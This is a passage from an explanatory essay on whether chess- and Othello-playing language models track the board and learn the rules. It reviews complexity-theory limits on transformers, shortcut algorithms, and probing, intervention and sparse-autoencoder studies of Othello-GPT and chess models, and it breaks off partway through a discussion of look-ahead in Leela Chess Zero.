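The amount of data needed to see every legal move depends on how players choose their moves. Suppose a position occurs 1,000 times in the records and players choose a particular legal move there once in 1,000 times on average. The chance that the move never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If players instead picked at random among 30 legal moves, that chance would be (29/30)¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in a hundred trillion. This is one reason researchers also train chess models on random games, even though nobody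 would learn to play well from them.

Few positions after the opening occur 1,000 times in any collection of games, so a model has to combine evidence from different positions. Knights move from f3 to g5 in a great many games, for example, so the model should learn that the move is possible. Combining evidence works less well when a rule and a habit look alike. Players never leave their king where an enemy piece can take it, because the rules forbid it. They also hardly ever leave their queen where a pawn can take it for nothing, because that usually loses the game. Both patterns are strong in the game records, and they differ only in that the queen pattern has occasional exceptions.

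Balogh and Jelasity say that training on the next token doesn't let a model distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones. This claim is too strong for a large collection that includes weak players' games, since those games contain blunders but no illegal moves. But for situations that players rarely reach, the records may contain no blunders either. Balogh and Jelasity also trained models on a different target, which spreads the probability equally over all legal squares. This target directly shows the model which moves are legal, but computing it requires a program that already contains the rules.

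A model that treats bad moves as illegal stays sound, meaning it plays only legal moves, as long as it recognises at least one sensible move. It can start to fail after strange play, when the usual moves are unavailable and it has to choose among moves its training gave it little evidence about.

### The limit on computation

Even a learner with perfect information about the rules has to apply them. A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers, however long the game has lasted, while the obvious way to follow a game is to update the board once per move. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use circuit complexity to ask whether the fixed depth matters. This branch of computer science classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them, and two of its classes are relevant:

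- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates may take any number of inputs and may test whether at least k of them are on.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of similar size can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

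Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC⁰ circuits can reproduce a single pass through a transformer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that this result holds when the number of layers is fixed and the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

The chess problem in the 2024 paper is to find the final board, given a starting board and a list of moves in UCI notation. Merrill and colleagues prove that this is NC¹-complete, meaning that it is as hard as anything in NC¹. Their proof uses chess moves to represent swaps among five objects. Black has a rook on a8 and queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. The moves a8a7, c8c6, a7c7, c6a6, c7c8 and a6a8 swap the rook and the queen on c8, while White shuffles a piece between a1 and b1. Similar sequences swap any other pair. Determining whether the rook is back on a8 after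 many swaps is therefore equivalent to tracking one of five objects through arbitrary rearrangements, a problem already known to be NC¹-complete.

If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track every such sequence, regardless of length. The proof depends on the notation, because in PGN the last move to a8 would begin with R or Q and reveal the answer. Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation may make tracking easier.

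Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, although most complexity theorists believe they do. The question was still open in November 2026, when *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) stated its own limits on transformers under the same assumption. A computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, appeared that month too. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional classes such as TC⁰ and NC¹.

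Membership in TC⁰ wouldn't guarantee success either. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that TC⁰ is only an upper bound, and that transformers with fixed precision can't recognise some languages inside it. Merrill and colleagues found a similar gap in practice when they trained transformers to follow sequences of rearrangements. The number of layers needed for 90% accuracy grew with the length of the sequence, both for an NC¹-complete problem and for an easier one that TC⁰ circuits can solve. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state at each step, needed only one layer. Either transformers can't express a constant-depth solution to the easier problem, or training doesn't find it.

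The strict result doesn't apply to actual chess, because it concerns sequences that grow without limit and ignores draws. Under FIDE's rules a game ends automatically once each player has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the shell game could run for at most twelve swaps. Captures and pawn moves run out too, which keeps every game below 9,000 moves by each player. For any fixed maximum length, some circuit of constant depth gives the right answer to every game, if only by listing them all. That circuit would be impossibly large, so the task isn't necessarily easy. The result also covers only a single pass through the model. A model that writes out the position after each move runs through its layers again for every token it writes, so the number of sequential steps grows with the game.

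### Shortcuts

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) describe methods they call shortcuts, which fall between updating the board move by move and memorising every game. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that updates its state with each input symbol. A shortcut computes the automaton's final state in far fewer sequential steps than there are symbols. For example, if the automaton is a light switch, where 1 means "flip" and 0 means "leave alone", a network can count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd, instead of following the switch through the sequence.

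Liu and colleagues proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, and that many have one of constant depth. The logarithmic kind combines steps in pairs, and it can be sketched for chess. The move g1f3 is an instruction to put whatever is on g1 onto f3 and leave g1 empty. If f3e5 follows, the two moves merge into one instruction to put whatever was on g1 onto e5 and leave both g1 and f3 empty. A merged instruction needs at most one entry for each of the 64 squares, however many moves it combines. Merging neighbouring moves, then neighbouring pairs, and so on, reduces 150 moves to one instruction in eight rounds, fewer than the twelve layers of the model that Toshniwal and colleagues trained. Castling and en passant complicate the scheme because their effect depends on which piece moved.

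A cruder shortcut is to trace a piece backwards. To work out what stands on e5, a model can find the last move that touched the square. If that was f3e5, it finds the last earlier move to f3, say g1f3, and then checks for any earlier move to g1. If there was none, the piece is the knight that started on g1. Attention suits this kind of search, and each step back takes roughly one layer. An average game has about 75 single moves and 32 pieces, so a piece moves between two and three times on average, and most searches need only a few steps.

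Both of these chess procedures give the true board whenever they run to completion, though neither keeps a board from one move to the next. But they fail in characteristic ways. The light-switch counter has to turn a total into "odd" or "even", and a network that learned to do this only for totals up to 40 may fail on 60. Liu and colleagues found that transformers learn shortcuts in ordinary training, and that these tend to break on longer sequences or when the mix of symbols changes. Backward tracing would break on a piece that had moved more times than the layers allow, such as a king driven around the board for twenty moves.

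### Right on familiar games and wrong elsewhere

In theory, then, a model could play legally through almost any human game without having learned the rules of chess. It might track pieces correctly only over short sequences of moves and mistake a few of the players' habits for rules. It might also have learned a version of chess that allows extra moves, because nothing in its training data showed that those moves were illegal.

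Such a model would track the board with a patchwork of methods, and the theory suggests a further test for this. If the model traces pieces backwards, it should make more errors when the relevant piece has moved more times, even when the games are equally long. If it has confused rules with habits of play, it should make errors early in games with unusual openings.

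## Reading and editing the board inside a model

A model can produce the same legal moves by tracking the board or by relying on a collection of separate habits, so researchers also look inside the models. They use probes to read the position from a model's activations. They also use *interventions*, which change the activations to represent a different position, and check whether the model's moves fit that position. Nearly all of this work uses models trained on transcripts.

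### How a linear probe works

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained probes on two small chess models. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the chess model on games that its training data did not include, and save one layer's activations at each move. In Karvonen's models these are 512 numbers.
2. Use an ordinary chess program to work out the true position, and label each of the 64 squares with one of 13 values: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to one player or the other.
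3. For each square, train a small classifier to predict the label from the 512 numbers. The chess model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Test the classifiers on games that are new to them and to the model.
5. Repeat everything on a network of the same design whose weights are still random.

For square i, the classifier is

Pᵢ = softmax(A · Wᵢ)

Here A is the list of 512 activations and Wᵢ is a 512 × 13 table of weights, the only numbers that change during training. Multiplying them gives 13 scores, each a weighted sum of the activations. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the most probable label is the probe's prediction. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, with separate probes for each layer and for White's and Black's turns.

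A linear probe is deliberately weak. Locating a rook requires following its moves through the game record, which a weighted sum of the record can't do. When a linear probe succeeds, the chess model must have already done most of the computation.

The untrained network in step 5 shows how well a probe can score when the model has learned nothing. Random weights still pass on some information about the moves, and the probe itself can learn that most squares are empty and that a1 usually holds a rook. Karvonen's best probe labelled 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger trained model and 74.7% in an untrained version of the same model. The baseline for the trained model is therefore 74.7%, not the one in 13 expected from blind guessing.

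An accuracy of 99.6% still means about one wrong square in every four boards. Because empty squares are common, Karvonen also reported an F1 score for each kind of piece. This score combines the share of the probe's predictions of that piece that are correct with the share of the actual pieces that it finds. The scores ranged from 0.983 to 0.998 in the larger model, compared with 0.47 to 0.67 in the untrained network.

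The 13 labels leave out castling rights and en passant, so even a perfect probe of this kind couldn't show whether a model had kept track of a lost right to castle.

### Questions put through the notation

Toshniwal and colleagues found the earliest evidence that chess models track the board by prompting them in chess notation, without a probe. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, for example, the only legal answers to the prompt "f1" are the squares the bishop on f1 can move to, which are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. The correct answers to the prompt "N" are the squares of White's two knights, f3 and b1.

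For the model trained on 200,000 games, the training data included the inserted piece letters before 15% of moves. The model located a piece of the requested type 99.6% of the time even when the player's next move in the game used a different type.

A second model, trained without the letters that showed the first one which squares held knights, named a legal destination slightly more often (97.7% against 97.0%). It must have learned from the moves alone that the piece on g1 moves differently from the piece on f1. With only 15,000 training games, however, the letters raised the share of legal destinations from 74.0% to 88.4%.

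Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a version that received the piece letters during both training and testing. Trained on 15,000 games, it found the right kind of piece 99.2% of the time but gave a legal destination only 87.0% of the time. Evidently, besides knowing which piece stands where, the model had to learn how each piece moves and what blocks it, and that took more games.

The notation allows these questions only about the side to move, so they cover only part of the board. The answers also mix the model's tracking of the board with its predictions of what a player will do. Toshniwal and colleagues checked as many of the model's most probable squares as the piece had legal destinations, so five squares for a piece with five, and only about 86% of the squares they checked were legal.

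### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked inside a network instead, using the simpler game of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each disc placed must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Discs never move or leave the board. A list of the squares played therefore shows which squares are occupied, but a disc's colour depends on every capture that has included it.

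Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million parameters, and its vocabulary is the 60 squares where players can place discs. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On unseen games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

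To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of Othello's four possible first moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was only 0.02%. The same board can arise from different sequences of moves, so this is stronger evidence against memorised sequences than against memorised positions.

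Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for probes on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, a small network with two layers, got only 1.7% wrong. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in a nonlinear form.

A nonlinear probe is harder to interpret because it might work out part of the board by itself. If it could do so from raw information about the moves, it should also have done well on the untrained network, but there it got at least 25.4% of squares wrong. This makes the objection unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because random weights may scramble the moves in a way that a small probe can't undo. The board was harder to read in the version trained on championship games, where the probe got at least 9.4% of squares wrong.

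### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they labelled discs by colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes got 99.6% of squares right, up from 75.0% with black and white. Guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game got 61.8% right.

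The change matters because the players alternate turns. Suppose a high value in some direction of the activations means "this disc belongs to the player to move". That value then indicates a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights after every move, but its weights are fixed. It can still recognise empty squares, which make up about half the board on average over a full game. If it did that and guessed the colour of each disc at random, it would score about 75%, which is what probes trained on the older labels scored.

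A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the experimenter may have trained it on the wrong categories. Nanda and colleagues warn against assuming that a network uses the categories that seem natural to a person. A probe can also succeed by computing the information itself, but that is less likely here. Their probe had no hidden layer in which to compute the colours, so its success removed most of the doubt about the nonlinear result.

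### A chess model trained on human games

The clean results came from random Othello games, and Karvonen reports that the same linear methods worked poorly on the championship model. Perhaps a model learns less about the board from strategic play, or perhaps 112,000 games were too few. Karvonen suspected the shortage of games and turned to chess, where data are plentiful, and downloaded 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

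The smaller of the two chess models has eight layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has sixteen layers and 50 million. Both read PGN one character at a time from a 32-character vocabulary, so they even had to learn that "f3" names a square. The smaller model makes legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. The larger model scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, rated at about 1300 Elo, counting draws as half a win. In a random sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

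The probes were most accurate at layer 6 in the smaller model and at layer 12 in the larger one. The larger model used twice as many layers to work out the position, rather than working it out early and using the remaining layers to choose a move. Its representation of the board was slightly more accurate.

A model trained on enough human games can thus develop a board that probes can read. Karvonen's comparison changes the game as well as the amount of data, so it doesn't prove that the size of the championship set was the whole problem. Linear probes are also less accurate on some properties of a chess position. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) tested them on 15 higher-level properties in Karvonen's model, and on six the F1 score fell below 0.95. Some of these properties, such as whether a piece attacks two others at once, depend on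 several squares. The model may compute them in a nonlinear form or not at all.

### From reading the board to editing it

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to reconstruct the board, but not that the model uses this information. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes probes as tools people use to test hypotheses about a network, which runs without them. A network could in principle compute the board as a by-product and choose its moves without using it.

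Interventions test whether the model uses the board that a probe decodes from its activations. The experimenter picks a real position and an imaginary one that differs on a single square, then alters the activations until the probe's output matches the imaginary board. The game record stays the same. If the model uses the decoded board, its predictions should now follow the rules for the imaginary position; otherwise, they should not change.

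Li and colleagues made the change in many small steps, each computed from the nonlinear probe. They edited the activations at the latest move in one layer and then again in each later layer, because otherwise the network partly restored the original disc from activations they hadn't touched. Nanda and colleagues needed only one addition per layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the list of activations, p is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the strength of the edit. Adding the "mine" direction turns an opponent's disc into the player's own, and adding the "empty" direction erases a disc.

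To score an edit, both groups took the model's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves in the imaginary position. They counted how many of these were illegal in that position and added the number of legal moves left out. The table gives the average number of these errors per position.

| Edit to Othello-GPT | No edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change one square, ordinary positions (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
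| Change one square, positions no legal game can reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit in the second half of the game (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Because the number of moves is fixed at N, each illegal move included takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per position therefore means that at least 94% of the positions had none.

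The same error count is also evidence that the edit didn't merely disrupt the network. Disruption would have upset the model's predictions for moves that are legal on both boards, which would have increased the errors. The model also can't have memorised replies to the unreachable positions, because they never occur in a game.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares matter for a given move. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that make the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as expected of a network that imitates strategy.

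The edits don't show that every prediction depends on the board. In some positions from about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues found that an early layer already ranked all the legal moves correctly, while their probes could read the complete board only from a later layer. This became more common as the game went on. By then most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so cruder cues may be enough to predict them. Edits still worked in these late positions, which suggests that the network combines the board with at least one simpler method.

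### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen's edit removes a piece. For example, when the larger model predicted that White would move the pawn on c2, Karvonen subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations at several layers. The game record still implied that the pawn was there. The model then produced five moves, sampled from its probabilities, and a program checked whether they were legal on a board without that pawn. The table shows the results over 5,000 positions.

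| Larger chess model | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| After the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Without the edit, most of the moves were illegal on the altered board because the model kept moving the deleted piece. The edit did more than discourage the model from moving that piece, though that alone could have explained the rise from 40.5% to 92.0%. The two figures in the bottom row differ by 6.6 percentage points, so at least that share of the moves must have been legal only on the altered board. A queen on d3, for example, can go to c2 once the pawn is gone. The unedited model made such moves at most 0.1% of the time.

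If the edit had only damaged the model, its moves would have been legal less often on both boards. The edit did do some damage. Afterward, 8% of moves broke the rules of the altered position, and the probes showed the other pawns less distinctly than before. In the smaller model, editing a single middle layer produced legal moves up to 85.5% of the time, while editing only the first layer produced them 7.7% of the time, compared with 41.0% with no edit. When Karvonen tried many edit strengths for each position, at least one gave a legal move about 98% of the time. That is an upper bound, because choosing the strength this way requires checking the answers first.

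In the larger chess model, the board that the probe reads influences the choice of move. This may not hold for other networks, because Balogh and Jelasity found little link between the probed board and the chosen move in most of their 24 chess models. A successful edit also doesn't show how the model gets from the board to the move. A single general procedure and a large collection of local rules that each check a few squares would both respond correctly to a missing pawn, and later analysis of Othello-GPT provides some evidence for local rules. Editing a single square is also a weak test of rules that depend on several pieces at once, because the rest of the position remains as familiar as before.

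### A vector for playing strength

A model that predicts human games can lower its loss by estimating how strong the players are, because strong and weak players choose different moves. Karvonen looked for this estimate with a probe that sorted players into those rated below 1550 and those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% on an untrained one.

To find out whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a list of 512 numbers, the skill vector. Adding it to the activations should make the model play as if the game were between strong players, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The larger model played 5,000 games under each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, with these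 win rates:

| Start of the game | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

Karvonen kept the edits weak enough that more than 98% of the moves stayed legal, because stronger edits made the model produce illegal moves and random characters. With these weaker edits, the model could still play very badly without breaking the rules, so at least in this network, move quality and legality can vary separately.

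The gain may be large after random moves because twenty of them look like the work of poor players, and the model then predicts what poor players would do. When Karvonen applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it classed 99.4% of them as low skill. The added vector would partly cancel that estimate and restore ability the model already had.

This makes it harder to test understanding with strange openings, as yosefk did by deliberately playing weak moves. A model may play worse after such an opening because it is imitating weak players, not because it has lost track of the board. But imitation explains bad moves much better than illegal ones, since weak players' recorded moves are also legal.

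### One board or many separate squares

A defender of the fragments argument could accept all of this and still say that the board is in pieces. The linear probes for Othello amount to 192 directions, three for each of 64 squares, and nothing in the method requires them to have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether they do. Their probe gives each square s a list of numbers r and each possible content c (mine, yours or empty) a list f, and it converts the activations into a table B that links squares to contents. The score for content c on square s is

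score = rₛᵀ B f_c

The probe uses the same lists for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on every square. With 52 numbers per square and two per content, it reached 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, while the separate linear probes used 98,304. Edits based on it left almost no errors, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once.

How much shared structure this reveals depends on the compression. With 64 numbers per square, the formula can reproduce any set of separate linear probes, and Lee and colleagues found that at this size their probe did little more than re-express them. The evidence for shared structure comes from the smaller version, which uses 52 numbers instead of 64, a modest reduction. They also chose the strength of each edit separately for every test position, so the error counts are best cases. Still, the success of several edits at once shows that the squares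 can change together without interfering much with one another.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) plotted the directions that linear probes found for the 64 Othello squares. Neighbouring squares lay next to each other, reproducing the grid of the board, although the network was never told which squares are neighbours. Part of this pattern may come from the probes, because neighbouring squares tend to hold similar discs and a probe can learn that correlation from its training labels. Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the same grid when they probed an untrained network, so only the extra clarity in the trained network is evidence about what it learned.

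A model of the game needs rules as well as a board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) probed Othello-GPT for the rules directly. It sorted illegal moves into three classes: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one that traps nothing, and making a move that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes on the activations after layer 5 could distinguish legal from illegal moves, and the three classes from one another.

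Cao and colleagues then tried to detect violations without training on labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, this measure ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The network's training data contained no illegal moves, so its activations may differ after an illegal move simply because the sequence is unfamiliar. Cao and colleagues leave to later work the causal question of whether an edit could push the model towards a chosen kind of violation.

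### General-purpose models

Very little work of this kind has been done on general-purpose models playing chess. In 2022, Li and colleagues suggested looking for a board in language models trained on text that included game records. Nobody appears to have published the full experiment since, which would probe a model's activations for the position after a list of moves, then edit them to change the model's reply. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of Claude, GPT or Gemini, but they could use one of the many capable models with downloadable weights.

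In the nearest study of board tracking, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. They trained each one both from random weights and from weights already trained on ordinary text. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top choice of move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With less data, earlier training on text often led to more illegal moves. After 20,000 random games, for example, LLaMA-2's top choice was illegal 41.5% of the time with earlier text training and 35.4% without it.

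Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how the squares relate to one another. They instead looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's, and found that the models' representations matched closely. They consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models represent the board. The match is stronger evidence that the models learned something in common, but networks trained on the same games could share shortcuts as easily as a representation of the board. And after a language model has trained on millions of Othello games, its activations are weak evidence of what it had learned from text.

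Other researchers test general-purpose models by their outputs. *ChessArena* (2025) includes a blindfold competition in which a model receives only the moves and an instruction to reconstruct the game. The model can write out its reasoning at any length, so success doesn't necessarily show that it tracked the position in its activations.

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) intervenes inside a general-purpose model that plays chess, although it doesn't probe for the board. Kshirsagar finetuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, on 12,002 chess positions in FEN. The model learned to reason partly in "latent thoughts", lists of numbers that it feeds back into itself in place of written words. Reinforcement learning then raised its legal-move rate from 48% to 61%. The model played just as well when Kshirsagar replaced the latent thoughts with random noise of the same size, or with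 one fixed list of numbers for every position, which suggests that it wasn't using them to analyse the position.

The model didn't need whatever the thoughts contained about a particular position. The FEN line stayed in the prompt, so the model could still read the board there, and the result doesn't show whether it could follow a game from its moves. It does show that a single intervention can easily mislead. Replacing the thoughts with exact zeros cut the legal-move rate to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. The noise test shows that the model had only failed to cope with an abnormal input, but without that test, the drop would have looked like proof that the model relied on what the thoughts contained.

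## How the board is computed inside a model

Probes and edits don't reveal how Othello-GPT works out the board from a list of moves. It may use one general procedure for flipping trapped discs along any line, or hundreds of local rules that together nearly always produce the right board. Whether Marcus is right that the pieces of knowledge never connect depends partly on which method it uses.

### A bag of heuristics

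In 2024, Karvonen and three other researchers studied individual neurons in Othello-GPT to find out how it computes the board. Each layer of the model has an attention step followed by 2,048 neurons. A neuron computes one number from the current activations and, when that number is high, adds a fixed list of numbers to them. The researchers compared these lists with the directions that linear probes had found for each square, which showed what each neuron changes on the internal board.

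One neuron in the second layer follows a simple rule (squares are named as in chess). If the latest move was a4, and b4 and c4 are both occupied, the neuron marks b4, c4 and d4 as belonging to the player who just moved. The rule doesn't need to check whether d4 is occupied, because d4 is one of the four centre squares, which have discs on them from the start of every game. A neuron in the first layer blocks the rule if b4 is empty.

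The rule is often right, because a new disc on a4 can trap everything between it and d4. But it doesn't depend on the discs' colours. In this made-up example, the two starting boards differ only on b4, and Black (X) plays a4 in both.

```
         Rule is right              Rule is wrong
       before      after          before      after
       a b c d     a b c d        a b c d     a b c d
   6   . . X .     . . X .        . . X .     . . X .
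   5   . O O X     . X O X        . O O X     . X O X
   4   . O O X     X X X X        . X O X     X X O X
```

On the left, the discs on a4 and d4 trap b4 and c4, which turn black. On the right, b4 is already black, so the move traps nothing along the row and is legal only because it traps b5 on the diagonal. The disc on c4 stays white, but the rule marks it as black. The researchers found that after such mistakes the network needs more layers to get the squares right, but eventually does because other rules outweigh the error.

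This rule applies to only one line. The same capture one row higher, from a5 to d5, uses different neurons. The probes' readings also rise and fall repeatedly over the first five layers, as they would if the model used many conflicting rules of thumb.

The researchers found similarly specialized neurons for the second step, getting from the board to the legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. In the fifth to seventh layers, neurons tied to a single move detected 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and barely affected other moves. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15%. Those neurons probably even out the predictions, since the best prediction for random games gives every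 legal move the same probability. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because a corner can't be a legal move at the start of a game.

The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned a bag of independent heuristics. They called this an interim result. They had traced only one heuristic about a disc's owner in detail, and they couldn't rule out a compact general procedure working alongside the heuristics. They also worried that the network was too large to be typical, because a network of the same size can learn chess and so has plenty of room to memorise special cases in Othello.

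### How much the rules explain

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether e2 holds an opponent's disc. In the sixth layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-described neurons with their trees left the network's predictions of legal moves accurate, while deleting those neurons sharply reduced accuracy.

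Singh and colleagues ran a finer test of whether the rules do what the trees describe. They chose one pattern that makes a move legal, switched off every neuron whose tree matched it, and compared the effect in positions with that pattern and positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move lost more than nine tenths of its probability in 34.4% of positions with the chosen pattern and in 7.9% of the others. The neurons' effect is therefore fairly specific to their pattern. But in about two thirds of the positions with the chosen pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so something else was also supporting it.

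Some of that support may come from rules too long for a decision tree with four questions. Singh and colleagues also cite Jim Maar's work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, and they don't regard these circuits as rule-based. The bag of heuristics therefore describes a large part of the network well, but not all of it.

As far as a linear probe can detect, the network has only one board, and its many rules all contribute to it. If the rules were separate, the network might instead keep several partial boards for different purposes. Singh and colleagues removed from the activations the directions that a linear probe used for each square, then trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate for guessing at random among a square's three possible states. Always guessing the most common state would do better, so the figure presumably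 gives the three states equal weight.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once to test whether the games share a board representation. One variant, NoMidFlip, has the same legal-move rule as Othello but turns only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. A probe trained on one game's boards worked nearly as well for editing the other's as the matching probe did. It would have been useless if the network stored each game separately. Another variant kept Othello's rules but scrambled the tokens for the squares. A single rotation of the activations converted one game's representation into the other's, so the board was not tied to particular symbols.

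The same opening moves can be legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced the network's choice between them to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the two games, 48% normally went to Othello moves. Adjusting the circuit could raise this share to 68% or cut it to 1%. The network had kept one shared board and added a small mechanism for the squares where the games differ. This is strong evidence of a common format for the board, though the rules that fill it in could still be local.

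### What sparse autoencoders recover

Both neuron studies assume that single neurons are the right units to examine. A *sparse autoencoder* drops that assumption. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a small number of ingredients:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x is the list of 512 activations, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and fᵢ is that feature's strength, which can't be negative. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* used 4,096 or 8,192 features. Training penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few are active for any one position. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder isn't trained to find a board, which is an advantage, but the experimenter has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

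The study trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess model of the same size. Many features only detected surface details, such as a particular token. Others represented recognisable chess facts. One indicated a knight on f3 belonging to the player about to move. Another responded to a rook attacking a queen, wherever the two pieces stood, so it was more general than the Othello rule for a4.

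The study used two scores to measure how much of the board the features contain. Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single feature for each piece on each square. Reconstruction measures how well the position can be rebuilt from all the features that are at least 95% reliable about some square.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
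|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A reconstruction score of 0.85 means the features missed at most about a quarter of the chess pieces, and 0.95 means they missed at most about a tenth of the Othello discs. Linear probes recovered nearly everything from the same activations, so the chess model represented the missing pieces, but the autoencoder failed to isolate them. An earlier attempt on Othello-GPT, which Cao and colleagues cite, found only 9 of 180 board features.

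The gap between the two scores may reflect how the autoencoder divides up the board rather than how the model does, so it isn't strong evidence that the model represents the board in fragments. Few squares have a reliable feature of their own, yet the features together recover most of the position, probably because some of them stand for common arrangements of several pieces. Training encourages such features because using one for a familiar castled king and its pawns incurs a smaller penalty than using five for the separate pieces, even if the model represents each piece separately.

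### Look-ahead in Leela

The best evidence that a network can learn something more like an algorithm comes from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the engine's move-choosing network without its usual search program.

Leela's network receives the position directly, with one token for each square and extra inputs for castling rights, so it doesn't have to track anything. Its designers also supplied a table of which squares a piece could reach from each square, and a final step deletes illegal moves from the output. The network learned to choose moves by training on games that an earlier version of the engine had played against itself. Leela is therefore evidence about what a network of this kind can learn to compute, but not about whether a model can learn the board or the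 rules from text, or even from a list of moves.

Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the mate, information about h4 should affect that choice before any piece has moved there. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activations for one square into the run on the original puzzle.

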